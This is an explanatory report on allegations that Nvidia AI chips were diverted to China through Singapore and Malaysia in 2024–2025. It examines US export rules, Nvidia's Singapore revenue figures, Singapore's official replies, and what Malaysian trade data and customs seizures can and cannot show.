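# Allegations of Nvidia chip smuggling to China through Southeast Asia, 2024–2025

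## The chips, the US export rules and the route through Southeast Asia

In 2024 and 2025, US officials, members of Congress and journalists alleged that Chinese companies were obtaining advanced chips made by Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI hardware, although US law forbids their sale to China without a licence. Much of the alleged traffic ran through Singapore and Malaysia, where companies bought the hardware openly and then, according to the allegations, sent it on to China. This is called diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user, use or country other than the one the buyer declared. Singapore has charged several people with fraud and US prosecutors have also brought criminal cases, but many of the people named in these cases have not been convicted.

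### From Nvidia to the data centre

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices and vectors, and that a GPU does many of these multiplications at once while an ordinary processor does few. Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs in generations. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 to Blackwell, which is newer and faster.

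Chips of this class mostly travel inside servers, usually eight to a machine, although a few loose chips would fit in a suitcase. Each server weighs well over 100 kilograms, costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs the power and cooling of a data centre. Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of these servers wired together.

A typical sale passes through five sets of hands, and each party knows less about the goods than one might expect.

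1. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Nvidia then sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Nvidia may learn who the eventual customer is supposed to be, particularly on a big order, but its own contact with the goods normally ends here.
2. The server maker builds the machine, records its serial number and asks who the end user will be, meaning the organisation that will actually run it. It can follow the machine as far as the delivery address. After that it depends on what the customer tells it.
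3. A distributor or reseller may stand between the server maker and the buyer. It handles orders and invoices, and if the server goes straight from the factory to the buyer, it may never see the machine at all.
4. The buyer takes delivery. The invoice can go to an office in Singapore (the bill-to location) while the servers go to a warehouse in Malaysia (the ship-to location). From this point the buyer alone decides where the machines go, and nobody further up the chain sees them leave unless somebody comes to look.
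5. The data centre houses the servers. Often it is only a landlord that rents out space, power and cooling, so its staff can see the machines in their racks without knowing who is using them over the internet.

A supplier can have complete paperwork for a sale and still be wrong about where the chips are, because the declared end user can ship the servers onward after delivery instead of installing them.

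### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, writes the chip rules. Its authority extends to re-export, which means shipping goods onward from the first country that received them, and to transfers between two companies inside one foreign country. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan fall under the same rules, because BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign plants make with US technology.

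In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and on 7 October 2022 BIS turned this into a general rule. The rule required a licence only for chips that reached set limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower data links. The H800 kept most of the H100's calculating speed for AI work, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China for about a year.

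BIS closed that opening in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's calculating speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, from 17 November 2023, the revision also required exporters to have a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company was located.

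However, the US did not require a licence for chip exports simply because they were going to Singapore or Malaysia. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy H100s without US permission, as long as the seller did not know they would go on to China. This made the region attractive to both honest data-centre businesses and smugglers, so a large shipment to Malaysia in 2024 was not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

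Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay just under the 2023 limits. It calculated far more slowly than an H100 but had more memory. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) lists 96 gigabytes for the H20, compared with the H100's usual 80, and reports that the Chinese company Tencent trained a leading language model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s.

The Biden administration tried to deal with the route through third countries in its last days. On 15 January 2025 BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with Singapore and about 150 others in the middle tier. Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration began withdrawing the rule on 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, according to the law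 firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*.

BIS issued guidance in its place, including a list of eleven warning signs of diversion for sellers to look out for, which the law firm Steptoe describes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Steptoe also notes that US export law defines "knowledge" broadly, so a seller can have it by being aware of a high probability that the buyer will divert the goods, even without being certain. A server maker that ignores signs that an order is suspicious therefore cannot rely on the buyer's signed promise to protect it.

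When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies abroad had lapsed too, because the rule had moved that requirement into a different part of the regulations. Quartz (2026) reported on the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in places like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without licences. BIS addressed the legal question on 31 May 2026, saying that the requirement had applied all along. The same guidance let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

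What Nvidia could sell in China changed several times over the same period. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20. That summer it agreed to grant some licences in return for a share of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying and few sales followed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a path for the much stronger H200. Under its new rule, officials consider applications case by case, instead of presuming to refuse them, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, while the B200, at about 36,000, is over the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rule cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

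The new path covered only exports from the United States to China. The text in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of refusal for chips coming from any other country and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. An H200 could thus travel lawfully from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer paid a 25 per cent tariff, and on to a licensed buyer in China. An exporter sending the same chip to that buyer from Malaysia would almost certainly not get a licence.

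*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. They then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong at the time, because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

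| Chip | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|
| A100 | No licence needed until August 2022 |
| H100 | Licence needed since August 2022, before volume sales began |
| A800, H800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | No licence needed until April 2025; some licences since |
| H200 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 for exports from the US |
| B200 and other top Blackwell chips | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |

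The latest change, on 19 November 2026, concerns chips that never enter China. Until then, US export rules largely did not cover remote access (renting computing power over the internet from chips in another country). BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS clear power over such rentals, but the Senate did not pass it.

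BIS acted anyway, using its existing power over the hardware. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, at about 15,800 per chip. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid the requirement. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

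Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. None of this was in force when the shipments at issue took place in 2024 and 2025.

### Four acts that are easily confused

News reports and political speeches often use "smuggling" for any way a Chinese company gains access to Nvidia hardware. The word has covered at least four different practices, some of them legal.

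One way Nvidia chips reached China was through sales that were lawful at the time. A Chinese company that bought A100s in 2021, H800s in the summer of 2023 or H20s in 2024 broke no US export rule, and later restrictions did not turn those purchases into violations. Gupta and colleagues describe how Chinese companies stockpiled chips whenever they expected new limits, and show how hard it can be to tell old stock from contraband. They could determine from Tencent's published code that it had used recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but the code alone was not enough to identify the generation. Finding Nvidia hardware, or even a Hopper chip, in a Chinese laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how it got there, which is one reason the argument over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has been so hard to settle.

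Renting is different because the chips stay at the location declared in the paperwork. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites press reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Writing in May 2026, Tan called such arrangements "perfectly legal". Both arrangements would be far above the new threshold.

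Some limits applied even then. BIS warned in May 2025 that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving US-regulated goods without a licence, if they trained models for Chinese parties that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It could list them even if they had broken no rule. Since November 2023, a Chinese company that owned the overseas data centre, instead of renting from an independent one, had also needed a licence for the chips. The legal status of earlier deployments of this kind may also be less settled than Tan's phrase suggests. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about it in the new rule. Still, a rental contract from 2024 or 2025 is poor evidence of smuggling.

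Re-export without a licence is smuggling in the ordinary sense. For example, a company in Malaysia might receive H100s and ship them to Shenzhen without a licence. This has broken US law since the controls on each chip began, even if the first sale to Malaysia was legal and the company has no office in the United States. It does not necessarily break the law of the country the chips leave. Malaysia did not require a permit for such exports until July 2025.

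The last is lying to a supplier, for example by telling a server maker that the machines are for the buyer's own data centre when the buyer plans to pass them on. In the United States, a false statement about the end user can support export charges because it helps show that the buyer knew what it was doing. In Singapore, the lie can be a crime by itself.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows multilateral regimes, such as United Nations sanctions, so it does not cover the US chip rules, which are unilateral. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but would investigate companies that used deception to evade controls they were subject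 to. The government kept this position in April 2026. When asked about a new US indictment, the Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that it would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", and that the United States had not approached it with information about any Singapore company or person in that case.

Singapore can therefore prosecute someone for deceiving Dell or Supermicro about a shipment of servers, but not simply for sending an Nvidia chip to China in violation of US export rules. To prove fraud, prosecutors would have to show that the accused lied to the supplier, but not where the servers ended up.

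### The main allegations by date

- December 2024: US media report that the Commerce Department has asked Nvidia how its chips reached China.
- January 2025: US officials begin to examine whether DeepSeek obtained controlled chips through intermediaries in Singapore.
- February 2025: Singapore charges three men with fraud over the supply of servers.
- April 2025: A committee of the US House of Representatives alleges that DeepSeek used controlled chips, and questions Nvidia about its Asian sales.
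- June 2025: An unnamed US official alleges that DeepSeek tried to obtain chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.
- August 2025: US prosecutors in California charge two Chinese nationals over chip exports, some of them allegedly through Singapore and Malaysia.
- October 2025: US media report a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers.
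- November 2025: US prosecutors in Florida charge four people over alleged shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- December 2025: US prosecutors in Texas announce a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including one guilty plea.
- March 2026: US prosecutors announce a further indictment over the alleged diversion of AI technology to China.
- November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

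## What Nvidia's Singapore revenue figure does and does not show

Much of the suspicion of Singapore began with Nvidia's own revenue figures. For the three months that ended on 27 October 2024, the company attributed $7.7 billion of its $35.1 billion in revenue, or 22 per cent, to Singapore. On paper, this made the city-state of about six million people Nvidia's second-largest market. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2024), part of the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) that it files with US regulators, lists $14.8 billion for the United States, $5.4 billion for China and $5.2 billion for Taiwan.

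The figure for the whole year was similar. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its report for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, attributes $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18 per cent of total revenue. Revenue attributed to Singapore had grown tenfold in two years, from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023, when the US first restricted the A100 and H100, while revenue attributed to China only tripled. The timing also looked suspicious, but the AI boom began in the same period and revenue attributed to the United States grew more than sevenfold, so fast growth alone cannot distinguish smuggling from ordinary demand.

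Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, took the figure at face value and wrote of "surging demands from Singapore". But kakashiii111, a pseudonymous commentator on Nvidia's accounts, called Singapore "the global rerouting hotspot" in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*.

Two members of the US Congress took a view closer to the second. On 29 January 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Michael Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser. Most of their letter is about DeepSeek (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20 and a ban on federal purchases of AI systems built on Chinese models. Their last request was for tighter controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of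 diversion, and their only example was Singapore's 22 per cent. They wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless those countries were willing to crack down on shipments to China through their territory.

The letter acknowledged that most of the hardware went elsewhere, saying Nvidia itself had revealed that "most of these shipments ultimately went to users outside of Singapore". But the filing cited in the letter's footnote states that "most shipments associated with Singapore revenue were to locations other than Singapore" and that shipments to Singapore "were insignificant". A reader of the letter would probably picture servers arriving in Singapore and leaving again, but according to the filing, nearly all of them never went there.

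### Invoices and deliveries

Until late 2025, Nvidia's table listed revenue by where the customer was billed, not where the hardware was shipped. These locations can differ because large companies often run their purchasing for many countries through one office. For example, if an American cloud company's Singapore subsidiary ordered and paid for $100 million of servers for a data centre in Texas, Nvidia would record $100 million of Singapore revenue.

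Nvidia gave this explanation on the day of the letter. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by The Star that the revenue "does not indicate diversion to China" because Nvidia's filings list customers by "bill to" location, not by where the goods go. The spokesperson added that many customers used business entities in Singapore to buy products for the US and the West. Nvidia repeated the point a month later in a footnote to its annual report, which said that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere".

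The figure also covers everything Nvidia sells, not only AI chips. Wccftech, a hardware news site, pointed out that makers of gaming cards such as Zotac operate in Singapore, so some of the revenue must come from gaming. Gaming can explain only a small part of the figure, because data-centre products brought in $30.8 billion of Nvidia's $35.1 billion in revenue that quarter, and the remaining $4.3 billion came from customers all over the world.

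A more serious complication is that the table covers only Nvidia's direct customers. Many of these are distributors and server makers that resell the hardware, and Nvidia records the revenue under the address of the company it invoices, wherever the next buyer is. Four hypothetical sales of controlled chips show how this affects the figures.

| Sale | Counts as Singapore revenue? | Counts as a delivery to Singapore? | Diversion? |
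|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company buys from Nvidia through its Singapore office, for a data centre in Texas | Yes | No | No |
| A data-centre operator in Singapore buys from Nvidia and installs the hardware there | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Singapore company buys from Nvidia, takes delivery in Malaysia and ships the hardware to China without a licence | Yes | No | Yes |
| A US server maker buys the chips in its own name and sells the finished servers to a Singapore company, which sends them to China without a licence | No | No | Yes |

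The first and third sales look identical in Nvidia's Singapore figures, although one is routine and the other is smuggling. The fourth sale does not appear under Singapore. That sale matters because smugglers are more likely to be able to buy from a server maker or reseller than from Nvidia, which mostly deals with big firms.

### The reply from Singapore

Singapore's government at first relied on Nvidia's account. In its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (1 February 2025), the Ministry of Trade and Industry quoted Nvidia's line about insignificant shipments and its explanation about Western customers. The ministry also repeated the company's assurance that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, a question US officials were already looking into. The statement contained no government figures.

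On 18 February, after the ministry had done some checking, Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1 per cent of the company's overall revenue. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's text of his answer, these products were mainly used in Singapore by major enterprises and the government. He was more cautious about the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore, saying "we understand" that it did not involve physical shipments into the country.

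Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, had filed a question asking why US agencies had flagged Singapore as a hub for illicit chip shipments to blacklisted Chinese companies, and what the government would do about the damage to the country's credibility. Not satisfied with the minister's 1 per cent figure, he compared it with Nvidia's own filing. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) records him as telling the House that Nvidia had booked $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024, of which about $7 billion came from Singapore and $12 billion from China, so that Singapore accounted for around 20 per cent.

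The figures are inconsistent, since $7 billion is less than 8 per cent of $91 billion. Lim had apparently compared Nvidia's Singapore revenue for the last quarter with totals for nine months. The nine-month figure for Singapore was $17.4 billion, or 19 per cent of the total, well above China's $11.6 billion. Lim's percentage was therefore about right, but nobody in the exchange corrected the dollar amount.

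Lim said that business hubs normally book inflated revenue, and that the cause was "legitimate accounting practices" and the handling of rules of origin, not really fraud. Lim did not accuse anyone of smuggling, but argued that a headline imbalance of this size invited action against Singapore whatever its cause. The US had just placed the country in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. Lim asked whether the foreign ministry had known about the imbalance, and whether helping this kind of trade was good or bad for the national interest.

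Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said there was "nothing unusual or unbalanced" about a large billing figure, because Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product and thousands of international companies run their regional business from the country. He said the real issue was whether companies were using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Like Tan, he promised action against deception, and he said the government would also look into the data if a trading partner raised concerns.

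Balakrishnan also said that 22 per cent of sales had gone through the books of entities in Singapore and that "only 1%" had physically come there. The second figure is a share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, not of its Singapore sales. Tan made this clear straight afterwards, and Gao and Heijmans (2025), in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*, also gave the figure as less than 1 per cent of worldwide revenue in the quarter to October 2024. That is at most about 4.6 per cent of the amount billed to Singapore. The comparison is loose, because some of the hardware delivered to Singapore may have been invoiced to other countries.

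### How much fits inside one per cent

The government's reply was a good answer to the claim that a fifth of Nvidia's products passed through Singapore. It is much weaker evidence that no smuggling took place, because even 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue is a lot of money.

One per cent of $35.1 billion is about $350 million in a single quarter. If an eight-chip server costs a round $300,000, this would pay for about 1,170 servers with more than 9,000 chips. That is roughly twelve times the 760 H100s that count as a significant amount of computing power under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. For the whole of fiscal 2025, Nvidia's annual report puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue, or up to $2.6 billion. The two limits are consistent because one covers a quarter and the other a full year, but people often quote the 1 per cent as if it applied to both.

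Later in February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors brought their largest chip fraud case so far. It concerns about $390 million of servers over more than a year, equal to 0.3 per cent of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue. The sum apparently covers whole servers, so Nvidia's income from the chips inside them would be smaller. All of the servers could have come through Singapore without raising deliveries there above 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so checking that total would not have revealed the alleged fraud.

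Tan also said that the hardware that arrived was mostly running in local data centres, which, if true, left less of it for anyone to ship on. This claim is more useful than the total but harder to assess, because Tan referred only to "our checks and the data that we have on hand" and did not say how officials had established where the chips were or what share he meant by "mainly". It is also unclear whether "products sold by Nvidia" included Nvidia chips inside servers that Dell or Supermicro had sold. If it did not, the ministry's figure would leave out the most likely channel for diversion.

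If deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, hardware worth up to 22 per cent of revenue was invoiced to Singapore but delivered elsewhere. Nvidia said that many of the customers concerned were buying for the US and the West, but it did not publish a breakdown by destination. A Singapore company that orders servers for delivery to Malaysia and then sends them to China may be committing fraud in Singapore, even if the servers never enter the country. The low delivery figure therefore indicates that little of the hardware passed through Singapore, but it does not rule out wrongdoing by companies registered there.

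The billing figure is not evidence of smuggling either. Nvidia would have reported the same $23.7 billion for fiscal 2025 whether smugglers had diverted 5 per cent of the hardware billed to Singapore, worth almost $1.2 billion, or none of it.

Records of individual customers could help show where the chips ended up. In April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia for information on customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020 (Claims Journal, 2025). They singled out Malaysia and Singapore, and asked who was ultimately using the chips. This was a far better question than the one in their January letter, although Nvidia's answers could be only as accurate as the information its customers had given it.

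### From billing address to headquarters

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to about 16 per cent in the quarter after the one that drew scrutiny, based on the annual figures and the quarterly total that Nvidia (2025) announced in February. It was back at 22 per cent, or a little over $10 billion, by the quarter to July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2*. That was the last such figure Nvidia published.

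In November 2025 Nvidia began to report its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. In a footnote to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the company said that the old basis often reflected centralised invoicing and that the new one is "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Nvidia no longer lists Singapore separately. It also recalculated earlier periods, so there are now two sets of figures for the quarter to October 2024.

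| Quarter to 27 October 2024, in billions of dollars | By billing location | By customers' headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Singapore | 7.7 | Included in "Other" |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Taiwan | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Other | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Total | 35.1 | 35.1 |

Customers with headquarters outside the United States, China and Taiwan, including all those based in Singapore, brought in only $1.1 billion. At least $6.6 billion of the $7.7 billion billed to Singapore, or 85 per cent, must therefore have come from companies based in those three places. Singapore-based buyers, whether legitimate data centres or front companies that gave Singapore as their headquarters, accounted for at most a small part of the total.

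The table also partly supports Nvidia's explanation about American customers. Revenue from companies with US headquarters was $4.8 billion higher than revenue billed to US addresses, so Nvidia must have billed American companies at least that much abroad. Nvidia's spokesperson had mentioned only products for the US and the West, but the same calculation shows that Nvidia billed Chinese companies at least $2.7 billion outside China that quarter. For the whole of fiscal 2025 the minimum is $7.9 billion, because Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) raises revenue from China from $17.1 billion to $25 billion. The tables do not show which foreign addresses these customers used, though Singapore is an obvious candidate.

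This is not in itself evidence of diversion. The US licence requirement already covered Chinese companies' purchases abroad, and Nvidia stated in its annual report that it had not received licences to ship the restricted products to China. If Nvidia followed the rule, the $7.9 billion was for products that needed no licence, such as the H20 and most gaming cards. In June 2025, kakashiii111 guessed that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through Singapore subsidiaries in a single quarter. The estimate is shaky because it is based on Singapore's revenue growing faster than usual, which can have many causes. Even if it is right, those sales were legal until April 2025.

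kakashiii111 was scathing about the new method and called it "a truly innovative accounting trick" to make awkward exports disappear. It is true that the row vanished at a time when Congress and the press were watching it. Yet the change also moved billions of dollars into the China row, which would be an odd thing to do for a company that wanted to play down its Chinese business. Headquarters are arguably the more relevant measure too, given that the US licence requirement depends on them. An earlier complaint by the same commentator, about the heading "Geographic Revenue based upon Customer Billing Location" in the annual report, seems mistaken. Nvidia had given the new label to figures that it was already sorting by billing location.

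Outsiders can no longer track how much Nvidia bills to Singapore, and the footnote on how much it ships there is also gone. If orders through Singapore offices surged after a new US restriction, the published accounts would not show it.

The new basis is just as poor at detecting smuggling as the old one. Nvidia counts a Chinese buyer's front company in Malaysia as Malaysian if it believes the company's paperwork, and does not count the company at all if it buys from a server maker. Sales to Taiwanese manufacturers pose a similar problem on a larger scale, because these firms build servers for customers worldwide. Nvidia estimated that in fiscal 2026 customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies. The other 24 per cent, which could be as much as $10 billion, went to end customers in places it did not name.

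In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) still sorts revenue by customers' headquarters, and specifies that it means direct customers. The estimate for Taiwan no longer appears beside the table, although revenue from Taiwanese companies had tripled in a year to $27 billion. Customers with headquarters in China brought in $7.9 billion. Nvidia earned $7.2 billion worldwide from everything outside its data-centre business, so at least some of the Chinese revenue was for data-centre products. The table does not show which products these were or which country Nvidia delivered them to.

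## Malaysia's chip imports and the Malaysian investigation

Exporters have to declare where they are sending their goods, so customs records can show declared destinations that Nvidia's accounts do not. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs from Taiwan in April 2025, according to Taiwanese government data posted online by kakashiii111 and cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The total for the first four months of the year was $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

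Imports varied from month to month, with the technology site ITC.ua reporting $1.12 billion for January, $627 million for February and $1.96 billion for March. April's imports were worth about 12 billion ringgit (RM), or roughly 9 per cent of Malaysia's total imports that month, judging by the totals in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025).

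Some headlines were more dramatic than the figures. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* compares 2025 with 2023. The same article reports that Taiwan's exports of computing systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year and 55,117 per cent since March 2023. The last percentage implies a starting point of about $3.4 million, enough for around a dozen AI servers, so it mostly reflects how little of this hardware Malaysia bought before the AI boom.

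Commentators inferred that buyers might be rerouting chips to China through Malaysia. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Taiwan's exports had begun to accelerate right after the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China. However, an analyst whose post Tom's Hardware reproduced offered two other explanations: buyers were rushing to beat new US controls due on 15 May 2025, or the chips were being processed in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere. The 15 May date was the compliance deadline for the AI Diffusion Rule, and it gave both honest data-centre operators and smugglers a reason to order earlier.

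Comparable figures for 2026 are harder to find because Malaysia's headline statistics group this hardware with other electrical and electronic products. Imports in that category were RM8.9 billion higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026), but the category covers far more than servers. The trade-data site OEC puts Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan at RM12.9 billion in January 2026, barely more than the reported value of GPUs alone in April 2025. GPU shipments had therefore probably fallen from their peak, assuming that Malaysian and Taiwanese officials count the same goods.

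OEC's figure for direct shipments from the United States, RM11.2 billion in December 2025, also covers all goods, so it does not isolate chips. Malaysia's total trade passed RM400 billion in a month for the first time in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026) reports, up from RM262 billion in April 2025. Electronics exports drove the rise.

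### How analysts get from a customs form to a suspicion

Exporters declare the type, value, origin and destination of their goods. They identify the type by a tariff code, whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. Statisticians add up the declarations. Analysts then pick the codes most likely to cover AI hardware, look for a jump in trade after a new US restriction, and consider whether the destination could use that much. If it could not, they infer that some of the hardware went elsewhere.

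The customs codes are the weakest part of this evidence. Nvidia classifies complete servers under 8471.50, and AI accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither code depends on the US performance limits, so an H100 can have the same code as a gaming card, and a server full of H100s can have the same code as an ordinary office server. The analyst who suggested a rush before the deadline had looked for AI chips under a third code, 8471.80. Import figures for the broader four-digit heading, 8471, combine AI servers with cheap laptops.

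Published totals also differ. TrendForce reports that Taiwan exported $2.4 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, while Tom's Hardware reports $1.87 billion. The gap of over half a billion dollars for one month is larger than the amount involved in the Singapore fraud case. The two figures may be based on different codes.

Declared import values cannot be reliably converted into numbers of chips because prices vary so much. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million in June 2026, or about $180,000 each, and 30 servers worth RM49.5 million in October, or about $407,000 each. At the lower price, $1 billion of imports would include more than twice as many servers.

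Both shipments seized at Kuala Lumpur's main airport were declared as components rather than servers, so a count of server exports would have missed them. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the paperwork for the June shipment described the servers as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the paperwork for the October shipment described them as electric components.

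Both shipments were also due to continue to another Asian country, and trade statistics normally exclude goods in transit. Whether goods held in a free zone, where ordinary import duties do not apply, are counted depends on how a country keeps its statistics. In October customs said they were closing in on a syndicate suspected of smuggling chips through the airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). But *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that officials did not name the chips' manufacturer, the recipient or the countries of origin and destination. The seizures are evidence of false declarations and missing permits, but not yet of a delivery to China.

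The declared country can also be misleading. Statistical offices generally record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If a Taiwanese server goes to Singapore and a reseller there sends it to Malaysia, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore while Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. The servers in the fraud case that Singapore brought in February 2025 had arrived there from the United States before going on to Malaysia, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia*. The widely quoted Taiwanese figures would not include those shipments.

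Records of individual shipments are more useful than totals because they sometimes name the product. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, used such records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s bound for two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, about the price of two servers. A larger study by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research organisation, covered six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. C4ADS concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips. This method cannot show how many smugglers keep the names of chips out of their documents.

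In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of a system reportedly found in a Shanghai data centre to one it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The system contained 72 Blackwell chips, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the hardware had reached China. In the trade statistics, this sale would have looked like any other export to Malaysia, because tariff codes do not identify individual systems.

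### Comparing both ends of the trade

Malaysia's import figures can show at most that hardware arrived in the country. Analysts can look for onward shipments using mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods.

The two figures rarely match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance, so they tend to be slightly higher than export values. In an analysis of US–China trade, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that a persistent gap between the figures is "direct evidence that one side is misreporting".

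The method is suited to detecting smuggling because the seller and buyer have different reasons to report a shipment honestly. A company sending H100s from Malaysia to Shenzhen may have wanted to hide the shipment from US officials, but the buyer had no comparable reason to hide it from Chinese customs, at least until Beijing began to discourage such purchases.

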